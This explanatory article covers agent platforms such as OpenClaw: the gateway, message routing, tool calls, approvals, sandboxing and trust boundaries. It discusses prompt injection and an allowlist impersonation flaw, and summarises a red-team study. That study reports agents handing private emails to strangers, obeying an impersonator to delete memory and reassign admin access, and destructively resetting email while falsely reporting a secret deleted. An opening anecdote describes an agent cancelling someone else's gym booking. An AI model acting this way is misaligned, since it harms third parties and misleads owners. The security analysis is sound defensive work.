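# Autonomous agent platforms: from chatbots to software that installs code and acts on a computer

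## How does an agent platform differ from a chatbot?

An agent platform is a program that runs continuously, takes requests from messaging apps and other sources, passes them to a language model, and carries out the model's instructions on a computer and in the user's accounts. The best-known example is OpenClaw, which the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. People install it on a laptop, a spare Mac or a rented server and message it through Telegram, WhatsApp or Slack. A chatbot replies with the draft of an email, but an agent platform can send the email, even while its user is asleep.

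An agent platform lets a model act on other software. Simon Willison (2026), in *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, quotes a message from an OpenClaw agent that was using Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 to work on an Australian gym's booking site. The agent had found that the site let anyone cancel anyone else's reservation. It tried this on the person at the top of the waiting list, which moved the agent's user from fourth place to third. In a plain chatbot, the same model could have explained how such a flaw works, but it could not have changed the waiting list because it would have had no access to the booking site.

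### From text to action

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation of it. If the text is a question, the continuation is usually an answer. The model keeps nothing of the conversation between outputs, so the software around it has to send the earlier text again every time. The context window is all the text the model reads before it produces its next output. Suppose a user asks about Tuesday's weather in Oslo and then writes "and Thursday?". The model can answer the second message only because the chat software sends the first one again with it.

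An agent needs a large context window more than a chatbot does, because its standing instructions, the files it opens and the web pages it fetches all have to fit in the same window as the conversation. Developers measure the window in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. For models that run on the user's own machine, OpenClaw 2.0 raised the limit from 8,000 tokens (roughly 6,000 words) to 64,000 (roughly 48,000 words), according to ETV Bharat's *OpenClaw 2.0 Released As The Open-Source AI Assistant's Biggest Update Yet* (2026).

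A model can only produce text, so the platform performs actions for it, such as reading a file or running a command. The model's structured request for an action is called a tool call. For example, the platform might include a note in the context window that a tool named `read_file` exists and needs a file name. The model then outputs the tool's name and `notes.txt`, and the platform opens the file.

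An agent platform runs tool calls in a cycle called the agent loop. The model proposes an action, the software performs it, and the model reads the result and proposes the next one. The loop ends when the model outputs an ordinary reply instead of a call. OpenClaw's announcement of version 2.0 gives an example in which a user's brother sends a message asking which iPad the user bought for their father, and the user tells the agent to find out and answer him. The model's first call would search the mailbox for a receipt. The platform would return a handful of matching emails, the next call would open the most likely one, and a last call would send the brother the product name. The user would give one instruction, and the task would take perhaps four passes through the model, with each pass after the first depending on what the previous action returned.

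The division of labour inside the loop matters for safety because the software that performs each action can also block it under a rule or ask a person for approval first. These checks are not always switched on. OpenClaw, for example, leaves command approvals off by default.

The loop also exposes an agent platform to prompt injection, in which an outsider places text in material the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. This can work because the user's request and a stranger's email arrive in the same context window. A chatbot that follows such text gives a bad answer, but an agent platform may act on it with the user's credentials.

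### Six tests for an agent platform

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent, and vendors apply the word to almost anything that makes a tool call. A narrower category needs properties that someone can check on a running installation. Six of them separate agent platforms from their neighbours reasonably well:

1. It keeps running between requests. After the user closes the chat window, the process is still there and still receives messages.
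2. It takes input from several channels, a channel being a route by which messages reach the agent, such as Telegram, Slack or email.
3. It holds credentials: passwords, logged-in accounts, or API keys, the secret strings that programs use to identify themselves to online services.
4. It acts on an operating system. It can read and write files and run commands, and is not confined to a fixed set of web services.
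5. It accepts add-ons from people other than its developers. For OpenClaw these include skills, which are folders of written instructions, and plugins, which are code that runs inside the platform's own process.
6. It can start work on a schedule, with no message from anyone.

OpenClaw's documentation gives a shorter list of what such platforms commonly offer: channels, tools, memory, skills and scheduling. The six leave out memory because it no longer distinguishes these platforms much from ordinary chatbots, many of which store facts about their users. They include credentials and continuous running because these determine how much damage a mistake can do and whether anyone is likely to be watching when it happens. A scheduled job that runs at night, for example, may propose a command that needs a person's approval when nobody is there to give it. Hermes Agent, an open-source platform from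 the New York AI lab Nous Research, refuses such commands in scheduled jobs by default, according to OpenClaw's review of its rival's source code.

The table applies the six tests to three familiar kinds of product and to two self-hosted platforms, OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, which users install and run themselves. Products within each familiar kind vary a good deal, so those columns give the usual design and note known exceptions. The OpenClaw entries come from its documentation. The Hermes Agent entries come from OpenClaw's 27 August 2026 review of Hermes code, a competitor's account that did not include a live test.

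| Property | Plain chatbot | Hosted assistant with tools | Coding agent | OpenClaw | Hermes Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps running between requests | No | Varies; OpenAI's "dots" work around the clock on OpenAI's servers | Usually stops with the session the user opened | Yes, once the user installs the background service | Yes, through its messaging gateway |
| Channels | The vendor's own site or app | Mostly the vendor's own apps | Terminal or code editor; Claude Code also allows control from the web or a phone | Discord, iMessage, Signal, Slack, Telegram, WhatsApp and others | Chat apps, email, command line, desktop app |
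| Credentials | None for outside services | Access to the accounts the user connects | Often whatever the user's login on the machine can reach | Keys for model providers, chat accounts and other services | Keys in the program's environment or in a vault |
| Acts on an operating system | No | Usually on the vendor's machines | Yes, typically in one project's folder | Yes; the sandbox is off by default | Yes, on the user's machine or a remote one |
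| Add-ons | None | Connectors that the vendor admits | Plugins and outside tools, depending on the product | Skills, plugins, MCP servers | Skills, plugins, MCP servers |
| Starts work on a schedule | No | Varies | Varies | Yes, and also when another service sends a signal | Yes |

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, programs and network addresses an agent's actions can reach. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol. Because the protocol is an open standard, one calendar connector, for example, works with many agents.

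The last two columns look nearly alike, but that similarity is little guide to safety. OpenClaw itself cautions that a table of features does not establish a security model. It emphasizes instead where the boundaries lie between parts that should not be able to use each other's powers, and whether code enforces a rule or the model is only asked to follow it. Two platforms could have all six features and still differ completely on both points.

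The boundaries of the category are blurred, as OpenClaw's default installation shows. The quick-start route runs the gateway, the central process that receives messages and passes actions on for execution, in the foreground of a terminal window. Until the user installs the background service, stopping that process stops OpenClaw, so it fails the first test, continuous running. Yet few people would say that installing the service turns OpenClaw into a different kind of software. Because continuous running depends on the user's setup, the category describes installations at least as much as products.

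Coding agents are harder to classify. These are programs such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex that read and change a software project and run its tests. Since February 2026, as Willison has noted, people can control a Claude Code session from the web or a phone, which makes reaching an agent from a messaging app much less distinctive. Agent platforms can also use coding agents. OpenClaw has its own loop, but its documentation describes plugins that instead hand the work to Codex, GitHub's Copilot or an installed copy of Claude Code. The vendor's loop then proposes and performs the actions, while OpenClaw keeps the channels, stored conversations, policy and saved state. The same copy of Claude Code can therefore be a stand-alone coding agent for one task and run the loop for an agent platform in the next. The platform still provides everything around the loop, which is what most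 of the six tests concern.

Always-on hosted assistants pass the first test without any installation. Xataka's *Hace un año instalé OpenClaw y he matado más agentes que Tamagotchis*, an opinion piece from a Spanish technology site, describes OpenAI's dots as persistent agents that work day and night from the company's servers. The user no longer controls the machine or has to secure it. These products belong to the same category as OpenClaw, but the vendor controls many of the settings that an OpenClaw owner would, so findings about one need to be checked before they are applied to the other.

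### From Auto-GPT to OpenClaw 2.0

The loop is older than the platforms. In March 2023 the developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT, an open-source program that gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a goal and let it write and work through its own list of subtasks, using web search and files as tools. Auto-GPT drew a lot of attention but often got stuck repeating itself. It ran in a terminal like an ordinary program, where the user started it on one goal and watched. By 2025 the loop had become dependable enough to sell, and Xataka names Claude Code, ChatGPT Agent and Manus as paid services that existed before OpenClaw became popular.

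OpenClaw started as a much smaller program. Willison (2026) traced its names through the revision history of its README, the file that introduces the software. The first entry, from the morning of 24 November 2025, calls the program Warelay and describes it as a command-line relay for WhatsApp that used Twilio, a commercial messaging service. Twilio was gone from the heading by early the next morning. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* gives a more ambitious motive, quoting the question Steinberger says he set out to answer: "Why don’t I have an agent that can look over my agents?" The two accounts are compatible, since a person who wants to supervise agents while away from the desk first needs a way to reach them from a phone.

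Warelay was soon renamed CLAWDIS, then CLAWDBOT, then clawdbot. In January 2026, according to the project's own history, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked for another change on trademark grounds. The program became Moltbot on 27 January, a reference to lobsters moulting, and OpenClaw on 30 January, because people didn't much like saying "Moltbot". Older articles and security reports use all of these names for the same codebase.

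The project's popularity grew fastest in the same weeks. By 15 February, Willison (2026) counted 10,000 commits (recorded changes to the code) from 600 contributors, and 196,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub. The latest figures, from GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*, are about 388,000 stars, 81,000 forks (separate copies made by other developers) and more than 80,000 commits by 26 August 2026. Half of the stars therefore arrived in the first twelve weeks, but about seven eighths of the commits came later, so most of the current code was written after public interest peaked.

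None of these numbers is a count of users. A star is a bookmark, and a person can star a project without installing it. By default, an OpenClaw installation sends the project only a check for new versions, so outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence. Xataka describes people queuing in Shenzhen in March to have the software installed, and so many people buying the Mac mini, a small desktop computer, that shops sold out of the versions with the most memory. The same article attributes the program's success to its being free and open source and to a chat window that users already knew. It adds that most owners still pay a model provider for every token.

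In mid-February OpenAI hired Steinberger, and the project moved to an independent foundation. The OpenClaw Foundation is an American non-profit funded by donations. It employs a full-time team, signs the releases and publishes the code under the permissive MIT licence, with no paid edition. OpenClaw emphasises this when comparing itself with Hermes Agent, whose developer, Nous Research, has venture investors and sells subscriptions at $20 to $200 a month. It tells readers to "pick the incentive" they prefer. The two do differ, but the foundation also has commercial ties. Its donors and partners include Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Tencent, all of which sell models, chips or computing time that agents use. Having more than thirty such organisations involved makes it harder for any one of them to control the foundation, but doesn't free it from commercial interests.

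Other companies and developers introduced similar products during 2026, which fall into three rough groups. Some build directly on OpenClaw. NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs it in a sandbox enforced by the operating system's kernel, and Xataka lists Xiaomi's MiMo Claw and LG's ThinQ Claw as also built on it. Others are independent programs for the user's own machine. Nous Research launched Hermes Agent in February, and the developer Gavriel Cohen wrote NanoClaw, a much lighter alternative to OpenClaw. Koetsier, in *NanoClaw is a new OpenClaw, but safer*, presents it as doing similar work without the "massive security risks", but supports the claim with an interview with Cohen rather than a test. The third group comes from large AI companies and includes OpenAI's dots, Google's Gemini Spark, Perplexity's Personal Computer and the Muse agent that Meta launched in September. Some of these are hosted,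 and others run at least partly on the user's computer. The founder of ai.com, who had paid $70 million for the domain, also advertised an easy and secure version of OpenClaw around the Super Bowl, but Willison found that visitors to the site could only reserve a name.

Hermes Agent is the competitor that has challenged OpenClaw in actual use. According to *Hermes Agent Challenges OpenClaw*, it moved ahead on a leaderboard of agents' daily token consumption compiled by OpenRouter, a model marketplace. Token consumption is better evidence of use than stars because someone has to run the software. But the leaderboard covers only traffic that passes through OpenRouter, and some users complain that Hermes needs more tokens for the same job, which would raise its ranking without it doing more work.

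OpenClaw 2.0 came out on 30 August 2026. Before that, the project had issued 106 releases in 230 days, then none for almost seven weeks. OpenClaw attributes the gap to the size of the new release, which involved 933 contributors, 569 of them new to the project, and more than 16,000 pull requests (proposed sets of changes). That was about half of all the pull requests the project had ever merged. The work had begun as a simpler installer and a better browser app. Because so much changed, anyone relying on an older security review has reason to check which version it covered. By early October the project had published OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026), with full backups and a way to discover installed skills.

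The most consequential addition in OpenClaw 2.0 was probably the shared cloud session, which lets several people watch, steer and take over one agent's work. Before that release, the typical installation had one owner. ETV Bharat reports that the project considers 2.0 ready for a single person or team but not for a product that serves separate customers, and that the project describes the sharing controls as conveniences rather than security boundaries. According to OpenClaw's own guidance, people who do not trust one another each need a separate gateway, and ideally a separate machine or at least a separate operating system account.

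## What happens between a message arriving and a command running?

Separate gateways matter because nearly everything the platform does passes through the gateway process. Suppose the owner of an installation has given the agent a tool for reading their mailbox and sends it a Telegram message, "summarise my unread mail and save the result to a file". The platform takes about ten steps to get from this message to the answer. Only a few depend on the model's judgement, and ordinary code handles the rest by fixed rules.

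*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes the components involved as they stood in April. OpenClaw has since renamed some functions and moved its command-approval rules from a file into a database, but its current documentation gives much the same order of steps.

### From the message to the model

The Telegram adapter receives the message. An adapter is the part of OpenClaw that connects to one messaging service and converts its messages into a common format, with fields for the sender, text, attachments and channel details. Voice notes are also transcribed at this stage, according to freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw*. If the transcription turns "don't delete it" into "delete it", the model receives only the mistaken version.

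The adapter then compares the sender with the channel's allowlist, the list of accounts whose messages it accepts. It has only the identity that Telegram supplies, so it cannot distinguish the owner from someone using the owner's unlocked phone. Suwansathit and colleagues found that multiple adapters made the same mistake of checking identity fields that could change on the messaging platform. This mistake is serious because everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority to use them, as OpenClaw's *Security trust model* explains.

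The sender check establishes who sent a message, but not who wrote any text quoted in it. When the owner replies to an earlier message, OpenClaw adds the quoted text, which someone else may have written, to the body of the reply under a label.

Next, OpenClaw picks an agent to handle the message, since one gateway can run several, each with its own workspace and stored conversations. It then picks a session, which is one stored conversation with its own history. The operator, meaning the person or mutually trusting team that runs the platform, can write rules such as "messages from this Slack channel go to the support agent". OpenClaw's *Channel routing* lists nine levels of match, from one particular person or group down to a fallback agent, and the most specific match wins. The routing code uses only labels that come with the message, such as the account and the group, and ignores its content,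 so a payroll question in the support channel goes to the support agent.

By default, every direct message joins the agent's main session, whichever app it comes through, so the owner can begin a task on Telegram and continue it on WhatsApp. But if two people can message the agent, they share that session, and OpenClaw's *Session management* warns that one could see the other's private messages. It recommends a setting that gives each sender on each channel a separate session. Group chats already have separate sessions.

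OpenClaw uses a session's identifier only to decide where to put a message, not as proof that the sender is authorized to do anything. For direct messages from outside apps, it looks up the tool and sandbox rules under a different identifier from the one it uses for the history. A Telegram message can therefore continue a conversation that the owner began at the computer without automatically getting the same tool and sandbox rules.

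The message now enters the gateway's queue, which runs one turn at a time in each session but lets different sessions run in parallel. Without this rule, two runs could write to the same conversation at once without accounting for each other's changes. OpenClaw also makes each run register as the current writer of its conversation, and the database rejects additions from a run that is no longer the current writer.

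People often send a second message before the agent has dealt with the first. If the owner adds "only the ones from today" while the agent is reading mail, the default mode, called steer, adds this text to the current run. OpenClaw lets any running tool finish, may skip calls that have not started, and shows the model the new message before its next decision. The operator can instead choose to hold such messages for a later turn or let the newest one abort the run. The queue holds up to 20 waiting messages per session. When it is full, OpenClaw drops the oldest and gives the model short summaries of them, so the model may act on a paraphrase of what a person wrote.

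When someone steers a run in a shared session, the run keeps the permissions it started with, whoever sends the later messages. OpenClaw's *Command queue* explains that if Alice starts the run, Bob can influence actions that use permissions she has and he does not. An operator can switch off this default behavior, in which case Bob's message waits for a new turn under his own identity. The default is convenient for colleagues who trust each other but would be a poor choice for anyone else.

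When the turn begins, OpenClaw's agent runtime, which runs the agent loop, assembles the context window. It combines OpenClaw's base instructions, the instructions from installed skills, files of standing instructions from the agent's workspace, the session's history and the new message. It also supplies the list of tools the model may call. The runtime enforces a length limit but doesn't check whether a piece of text should be included. Suwansathit and colleagues point out that the runtime gives instructions from an installed skill the same trust as instructions from the operator.

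Plugins can intervene here too. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* describes hooks, fixed points in a run at which OpenClaw calls a plugin's code. One hook lets a plugin add text to the prompt or shorten the list of tools, and another lets it answer in the model's place. A company could use the first hook, for instance, to remove the file-writing tool from conversations in a public channel. A faulty or malicious plugin can make the same kinds of changes, and the owner sees only the Telegram chat.

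### From the model to the computer

The runtime sends the whole context window to the model, which usually runs on an outside company's servers. The model has more information about the request than any other component, since it is the only one that interprets what the owner wants. But it has only text to go by, so it can't independently verify that the message came from the owner, that a skill matches its description or that a file is up to date.

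In this case its first output is a tool call that requests the unread mail. Before running the call, OpenClaw checks the arguments against the tool's schema, which defines the fields the tool accepts and the type of value each must hold. This catches a missing mailbox name or a word where a number should be, but not a well-formed request for the wrong mailbox. Plugins get another hook at this point and can block the call. A lower-priority plugin cannot reverse the block.

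The mail tool returns the messages, the runtime adds them to the window, and the model reads them. Prompt injection can enter at this point. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that if the model obeys an email, the runtime cannot distinguish the resulting tool call from one the operator intended. The allowlist used in the sender check at the start covers only people who message the agent, and no similar check covers who wrote the emails before they reach the model.

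The model can now save its summary by calling a tool that writes files, or by calling `exec`, which runs shell commands, and having a command create the file. Only `exec` goes through the command check. OpenClaw's *Exec tool* warns that turning off the file-writing tools does not make `exec` read-only, so operators who want an agent that cannot change files have to account for both.

If the model chooses `exec`, OpenClaw must decide where the command will run. The default setting, `auto`, selects the sandbox if one is active and the gateway's own machine if not. The command can also run on a node, which is a computer or phone that the operator has paired with the gateway. The model can name a location in its call, but the tool's description lists only the locations that the operator's policy permits. Under `auto`, OpenClaw rejects the model's requests for the gateway's machine or a node while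 a sandbox is active. The only way out of the sandbox is elevated mode, which works only if the operator has enabled it.

Code enforces these restrictions, so they hold even if an email has completely misled the model. But they require a sandbox, and by default there is none. Without one, the command runs directly on the host, with what Suwansathit and colleagues describe as full access to its files and processes.

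The machine that will run the command checks it first. The check combines the policy in OpenClaw's settings with a second policy stored on that machine, and the stricter one normally applies. Approvals are off by default, so an unmodified installation runs the command without requiring approval. An operator can change this to block all commands, allow only listed programs, or ask a person about anything not on the list.

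If the operator has turned approvals on, the owner sees the proposed command and accepts or refuses it. OpenClaw ties the acceptance to the exact arguments, the folder and the program file, and checks the program again before launch. If the owner approves running a script called `report.py` and another process changes it before launch, OpenClaw refuses to run it. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* cautions that this protection is incomplete, since a script may load other files that the check does not cover. The check also does not help if the owner approves a harmful command because it looks routine.

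The command runs, its output goes back into the model's context window, and the model writes a reply, perhaps "Done, I've saved a summary of 14 messages". OpenClaw sends this to the Telegram chat where the request came from. The model doesn't choose the channel for its reply, which prevents mistakes such as posting a summary of private mail in a work group. But if the agent has a tool for sending messages, it can still write to someone else through a separate tool call.

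OpenClaw can confirm that the reply arrived, but "Done" is only the model's claim that the task succeeded. The platform adds an automatic warning about a failed tool only if the run ends in a failure and the user would otherwise get no reply. So if saving the file fails and the model still writes "Done", the owner gets no warning. The stored conversation may show the error, and a separate log keeps result codes without the contents of messages or commands, but the owner has to open the file to be sure it was saved.

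### When nobody has sent a message

Suppose the owner wants a new summary every weekday at seven. OpenClaw stores this as a cron job, a task that starts at set times. At seven, no message arrives, so no adapter is involved and there is no sender to check. The scheduler starts a run from the stored instruction without checking whether its creator was entitled to create the job. OpenClaw records who created the job, but that record doesn't change the job's permissions.

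Each run of a cron job gets a fresh session and goes through a separate part of the queue, so a slow job does not delay replies to people. In an ordinary run, each attempt with a model can last up to 48 hours by default, and switching to a backup model restarts that limit. The scheduler adds its own time limit for cron jobs, which keeps counting through a switch. This is sensible because a scheduled job, unlike a reply someone is waiting for, may run when nobody is there to stop it.

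From there the trace is the same until the command check, where the absence of a person matters most. If the operator requires approval and nobody can answer, OpenClaw now refuses the command by default, as Hermes Agent does in scheduled jobs. The earlier May 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* gave the default for an unanswered prompt as `full`, which adds no restriction of its own. Anyone who turned approvals on before the change may want to check what their installation does when nobody is there to answer. If approvals are off, the new default has no effect, because commands run without a prompt.

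OpenClaw is stricter about reporting failure in automated work than in a chat. If it denies a command in a scheduled job, it records the job as failed, even if the model then writes a positive summary. The owner can therefore see the failure in the job history instead of relying on the model's account.

A webhook works similarly, except that another program supplies the trigger. It is an address where an outside service sends a web request when something happens, such as a mail service announcing a new message. OpenClaw keeps each webhook's session separate from the others. The request may also carry text, which Suwansathit and colleagues list as one way an attacker can get material to the model. Even a genuine mail service can pass on the subject line of a hostile email.

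Separate sessions determine only which history is in the model's context window at the start. By default, any agent with tools and no sandbox can use OpenClaw's session tools to list, read and search every conversation on the gateway, including those of other agents. A webhook run that begins without the owner's private messages could therefore fetch them with a tool call. An operator can restrict this access. Running a session in a sandbox also restricts what that session can read, but other agents outside a sandbox can still read its conversation.

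OpenClaw also starts some turns itself. In a recurring turn called a heartbeat, the agent checks for anything that needs attention, using a designated session rather than a new one each time. A restart can also trigger work. If the gateway shuts down in an orderly way while the agent is partway through the mail summary, the gateway leaves a marker. When it restarts, it prompts the agent to inspect files, processes and outside actions before continuing, because the gateway cannot always determine whether an email was sent just before the shutdown. Repeating a summary is harmless, but the same uncertainty could be expensive if the task involved a payment.

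### Why so much depends on the gateway

The gateway takes part in almost every step of the trace. It maintains the connections to the messaging apps, owns the sessions, runs the queue and forwards commands to nodes. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* shows the phone apps, the web page and the command-line program all connecting to this one process. Using a single process has safety advantages. An operator can stop work, change a policy or remove a device in one place, and OpenClaw can enforce one turn at a time in each session because no other process starts turns there.

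The same arrangement makes a break-in serious, because an intruder who controls the gateway can start runs, read stored conversations and send commands to nodes without having to trick the model. Suwansathit and colleagues conclude that a compromised gateway gives access to every component it connects. They studied 470 security advisories, which are reports of specific software flaws, and 121 concerned the gateway's connection interface, more than any other part. That count partly reflects where researchers looked, so it is weaker evidence than the architecture.

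Sandboxing does little to change this. OpenClaw sandboxes the agent's tool calls but not the gateway process or the plugins that run inside it. Under OpenClaw's trust model, anyone who can edit the gateway's settings or stored data counts as a trusted operator. If the mail agent runs commands on the gateway's machine under the same user account, it may be able to edit those files with an ordinary shell command.

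Several measures make a break-in harder. By default, the gateway listens only on an address that other computers cannot reach. New devices generally need approval before they can connect, although OpenClaw can automatically approve connections from the same machine. Devices must also prove their identity with a cryptographic signature each time they connect. Once a caller has authenticated, OpenClaw trusts it across the whole gateway. Named roles limit what colleagues can do, but they are not meant to stop a malicious user.

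Each node checks commands against its own approval policy, which gives it partial protection against a hijacked gateway. A laptop whose owner requires approval for every command could block one sent by the intruder. But nodes, too, allow commands without approval by default. OpenClaw also lets operators change a node's policy remotely, so an intruder with an operator's powers might be able to relax the policy before sending a command.

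### Other ways to divide the work

Claude Code arranges the same parts differently. Anthropic's *Channels reference* describes each channel as an MCP server that pushes events into a Claude Code session, a feature still in research preview. A channel's developer puts the sender check in that server, gives the model a tool for replying, and can have the server relay permission requests. The mail request would go from Telegram to the Telegram channel's server and then directly into one session, with no gateway to choose among agents.

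This separation limits how far a single fault can spread. A flaw in the Telegram server would expose that channel and the session it feeds, but not automatically a Slack server with its own credentials. The drawback is that each server has to implement the sender check correctly. OpenClaw has this problem too, since its adapters check senders separately, but its gateway provides a common place for later rules. Dividing the system into servers also does little to protect the computer. If the session and the servers all run under the owner's user account, a harmful command can reach anything that account can.

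Containers deal with that second problem. A container is a kind of sandbox with its own view of files and programs, and OpenClaw can create one per agent when sandboxing is on. A bad command from a mail agent then can't directly reach a coding agent's files unless the operator has shared them. The agent loop, the stored conversations and the connections to messaging apps stay outside the containers, in the gateway.

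A stricter design would put each agent's entire loop, with its history and credentials, inside its own container. The process outside would only need to receive messages and pass them to the right container. A hostile plugin in the mail agent could then reach only that agent's secrets. The outer process would still be worth attacking, because it could send false messages to every agent, but it would hold much less of their data. The design would also lose conveniences that OpenClaw offers by default, such as letting agents search one another's conversations.

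OpenClaw recommends a similar arrangement for companies that host agents for several customers, with a complete, isolated gateway for each customer. This copies the whole structure rather than dividing it, so a compromised gateway is as damaging as before within one customer's installation, but the intruder has to break into the next customer's gateway separately.

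## Who can give the agent orders?

OpenClaw does not protect people on the same gateway from one another, so each customer needs a separate gateway. Its rule is one trust boundary per gateway. A trust boundary separates parties who should not be able to use each other's data or powers. Within that boundary, OpenClaw supports either a single operator or a team whose members trust one another. An operator who wants to admit anyone else needs to know how much that person could make the agent do.

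Some people can command the agent, meaning the platform accepts their messages as requests and starts a run to carry them out. Many more can only influence it, by writing something the agent reads while working on someone else's request. When an owner asks for a summary of unread mail, the owner commands the agent and the people who wrote the mail influence it. OpenClaw's May 2026 security guide calls the controls on commanding "trigger authorization" and some of the controls on influence "context visibility".

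### Pairing, allowlists and group rules

The operator can list in advance which accounts may send the agent direct messages, or use pairing. Under pairing, a stranger who messages the agent receives a short code, and the agent does not process the message. If the operator approves the code, OpenClaw adds the account to a stored allowlist. The operator can also open direct messages to everyone, but has to choose this explicitly.

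Group chats need more rules, because most messages in them are not meant for the agent. The operator can choose which groups the agent answers in, which members can start a run, and whether those members have to mention the agent by name. The mention rule keeps the agent out of other people's conversations, but it does not check identity, since any permitted member can type the name.

These settings control who can message the agent, but everyone they admit shares its authority to use its tools. This causes many ordinary problems, and OpenClaw describes most failures as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked".

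Giving each person a separate session does not divide this authority, because all the sessions have access to the same tools and files. The session identifier only routes messages. Everyone in a Slack channel writes to the same session, so its identifier does not distinguish between them. A session reserved for one sender is labeled with that sender, but an operator logged in to the gateway can normally open it by name.

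An allowlist also does little to limit whose text can influence the agent. By default, OpenClaw keeps quoted replies, thread history and forwarded text in the model's context window, whoever wrote them. Suppose a contractor who is not on the allowlist posts in a Slack channel. The contractor cannot start a run, but if a permitted colleague replies to the post and mentions the agent, the model may read the contractor's words too. The operator can restrict this extra text to permitted senders, but that filter covers only chat messages, not web pages or emails that the agent fetches with a tool.

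### Counting the people in an example

Suppose the owner of an installation messages an agent on Telegram, and the agent has access to the owner's private files. Five colleagues message the same agent in a Slack channel that the owner has not joined. The agent also reads the inbox of a public email address where customers send questions.

Six people can give this agent orders, but anyone can influence it by writing to the public address. If a colleague asked the agent for something from the owner's private files, the platform would treat the request as legitimate. A stranger isn't authorized to make that request, but their email could have the same result if the model treated part of it as an instruction.

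The owner could split the work between a personal agent, which has the private files and answers only on Telegram, and a team agent, which handles Slack and the public mailbox. The table shows how the counts change if neither agent can reach the other.

| Agent | Can command it | Can influence it without commanding it |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everything | 6 people | Anyone who sends an email |
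| Personal agent after the split | 1 person | Nobody through these three channels |
| Team agent after the split | 5 people | Anyone who sends an email |

After the split, one person instead of six can command an agent with access to the private files, and customers' emails no longer reach an agent with that access. The team agent is as exposed to the public as the original agent was, but an attacker can reach less through it.

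A public mailbox is safest with the agent that could do the least harm if misused. If the owner gave the mailbox to the personal agent, the numbers of commanders would stay at one and five, but strangers' text would again reach an agent that can open private files.

A second agent on the same gateway does not achieve these counts by default, because agents without a sandbox can read each other's sessions and send each other messages. A colleague could ask the team agent to pass a request to the personal agent, and a hostile email might cause the team agent to do the same. If indirect routes count, all six people and the public can still reach the personal agent.

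When agents with different purposes share a gateway, OpenClaw recommends restricting their access to each other's sessions or turning off messages between them. People who might attack one another still need separate gateways.

Under OpenClaw's guidance, the five colleagues could share one company agent if they are all within the same trust boundary and the agent does only company work. It should have its own machine, virtual machine or container, and its own browser profile. Nobody should sign it in to a personal Apple or Google account or password manager. By this standard, the mistake in the original arrangement was giving the shared agent access to the owner's private files.

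### The display-name flaw

The count of six also depends on the adapters recognising the right accounts, and in early 2026 many of them could let in someone else. Messaging services usually give each account a permanent identifier, along with a display name or username that its holder can change. Several OpenClaw adapters accepted either one as a match for the allowlist. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute 13 of the 35 channel adapter advisories in their February 2026 records to this mistake, which affected Telegram, Discord, Google Chat, Matrix and iMessage, among others. Suwansathit and colleagues again identify changeable identities as the recurring cause in the larger set of 119 channel advisories from mid-April.

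Nextcloud Talk, an open-source chat service, is the simplest case. An operator might put `alice` on the allowlist, meaning the account with that permanent identifier. Any other user could then pass the check without special privileges by changing their display name to "alice".

On Telegram, the same thing could happen without an attack. A user can give up a username, and someone else can then register it. If the operator had listed `@alice`, the new holder would have gained Alice's access to the agent, possibly without knowing the agent existed.

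OpenClaw's automated tests had required this behavior. One passed only if the Telegram adapter accepted a group member whom the operator had listed by username. The fix reversed that test and removed the code that compared names, so that only a permanent identifier could match a particular person.

This change alone would have locked out people whom operators had listed by username. OpenClaw therefore added a tool that looks up each listed Telegram username and replaces it with the account number of whoever holds it now. If someone else had taken over the username by then, the tool would presumably make that person's access permanent, so an operator with an old allowlist has reason to check the result.

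The flaw recurred because each adapter had its own sender check. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that one shared check would have prevented all 13 advisories.

An operator can still bring the flaw back with a setting that restores name matching, which OpenClaw's May 2026 guide lists for eight channels, including Slack, Discord and Microsoft Teams. The setting's name begins with `dangerously`, and OpenClaw's command for finding risky settings, the security audit, warns the operator if the setting is on.

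### Twenty researchers and six agents

An allowlist does not help when the operator intends to let many people in. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested how agents behave in that situation, using six OpenClaw agents, four on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner, an email account, files it kept between conversations, and its own virtual machine (a simulated computer isolated from the real one). The agents could run any shell command, and some had administrator rights.

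Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents by email and on Discord, a group chat service, and tried to make them fail. The team looked for examples of what could go wrong and did not measure how often it would. It reported eleven cases of harmful or unwanted behaviour and five in which the agents withstood an attack or responded sensibly.

The agents carried out most requests from people other than their owners, as long as the requests did not look obviously harmful. They listed and moved files, ran commands and handed over private mail. A researcher complained to an agent called Ash about missing emails, said that time was running out and asked for a list of recent messages. Ash returned 124 records of senders and subjects, most of them unrelated to him. When he then asked for the contents, Ash supplied the text of nine unrelated emails.

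The wording of a request made a large difference. Another agent, Jarvis, managed a mailbox where the team had planted a fictional man's social security number, bank details and medical information. Jarvis refused a direct request for the number, but when a researcher asked for the full emails, it sent them without removing the number or the other private details.

The most damaging case also involved a display name. A researcher changed theirs on Discord to "Chris", the name of Ash's owner. In their existing channel, Ash compared the permanent user numbers and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the session had no record of the earlier exchange, and Ash accepted the name as proof. When told to, it deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character. It also let the impostor change Ash's name and reassign administrative access.

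Unlike the flaw in the adapters, this one arose because the model had to decide who the owner was. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent Discord number in the agent's instructions. That would give the model a better identifier to compare, but it would still have to make the comparison every time. An allowlist check in code does not depend on the model's judgement, but it would have helped here only if the team had been willing to shut out the other researchers.

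Some agents also caused damage while trying to help. A researcher asked Ash to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting a single message, so after asking for confirmation it reset its whole local email setup. It reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the email on the provider's website. In another test, a researcher asked two agents to respond to each other's messages, and they did so for at least nine days.

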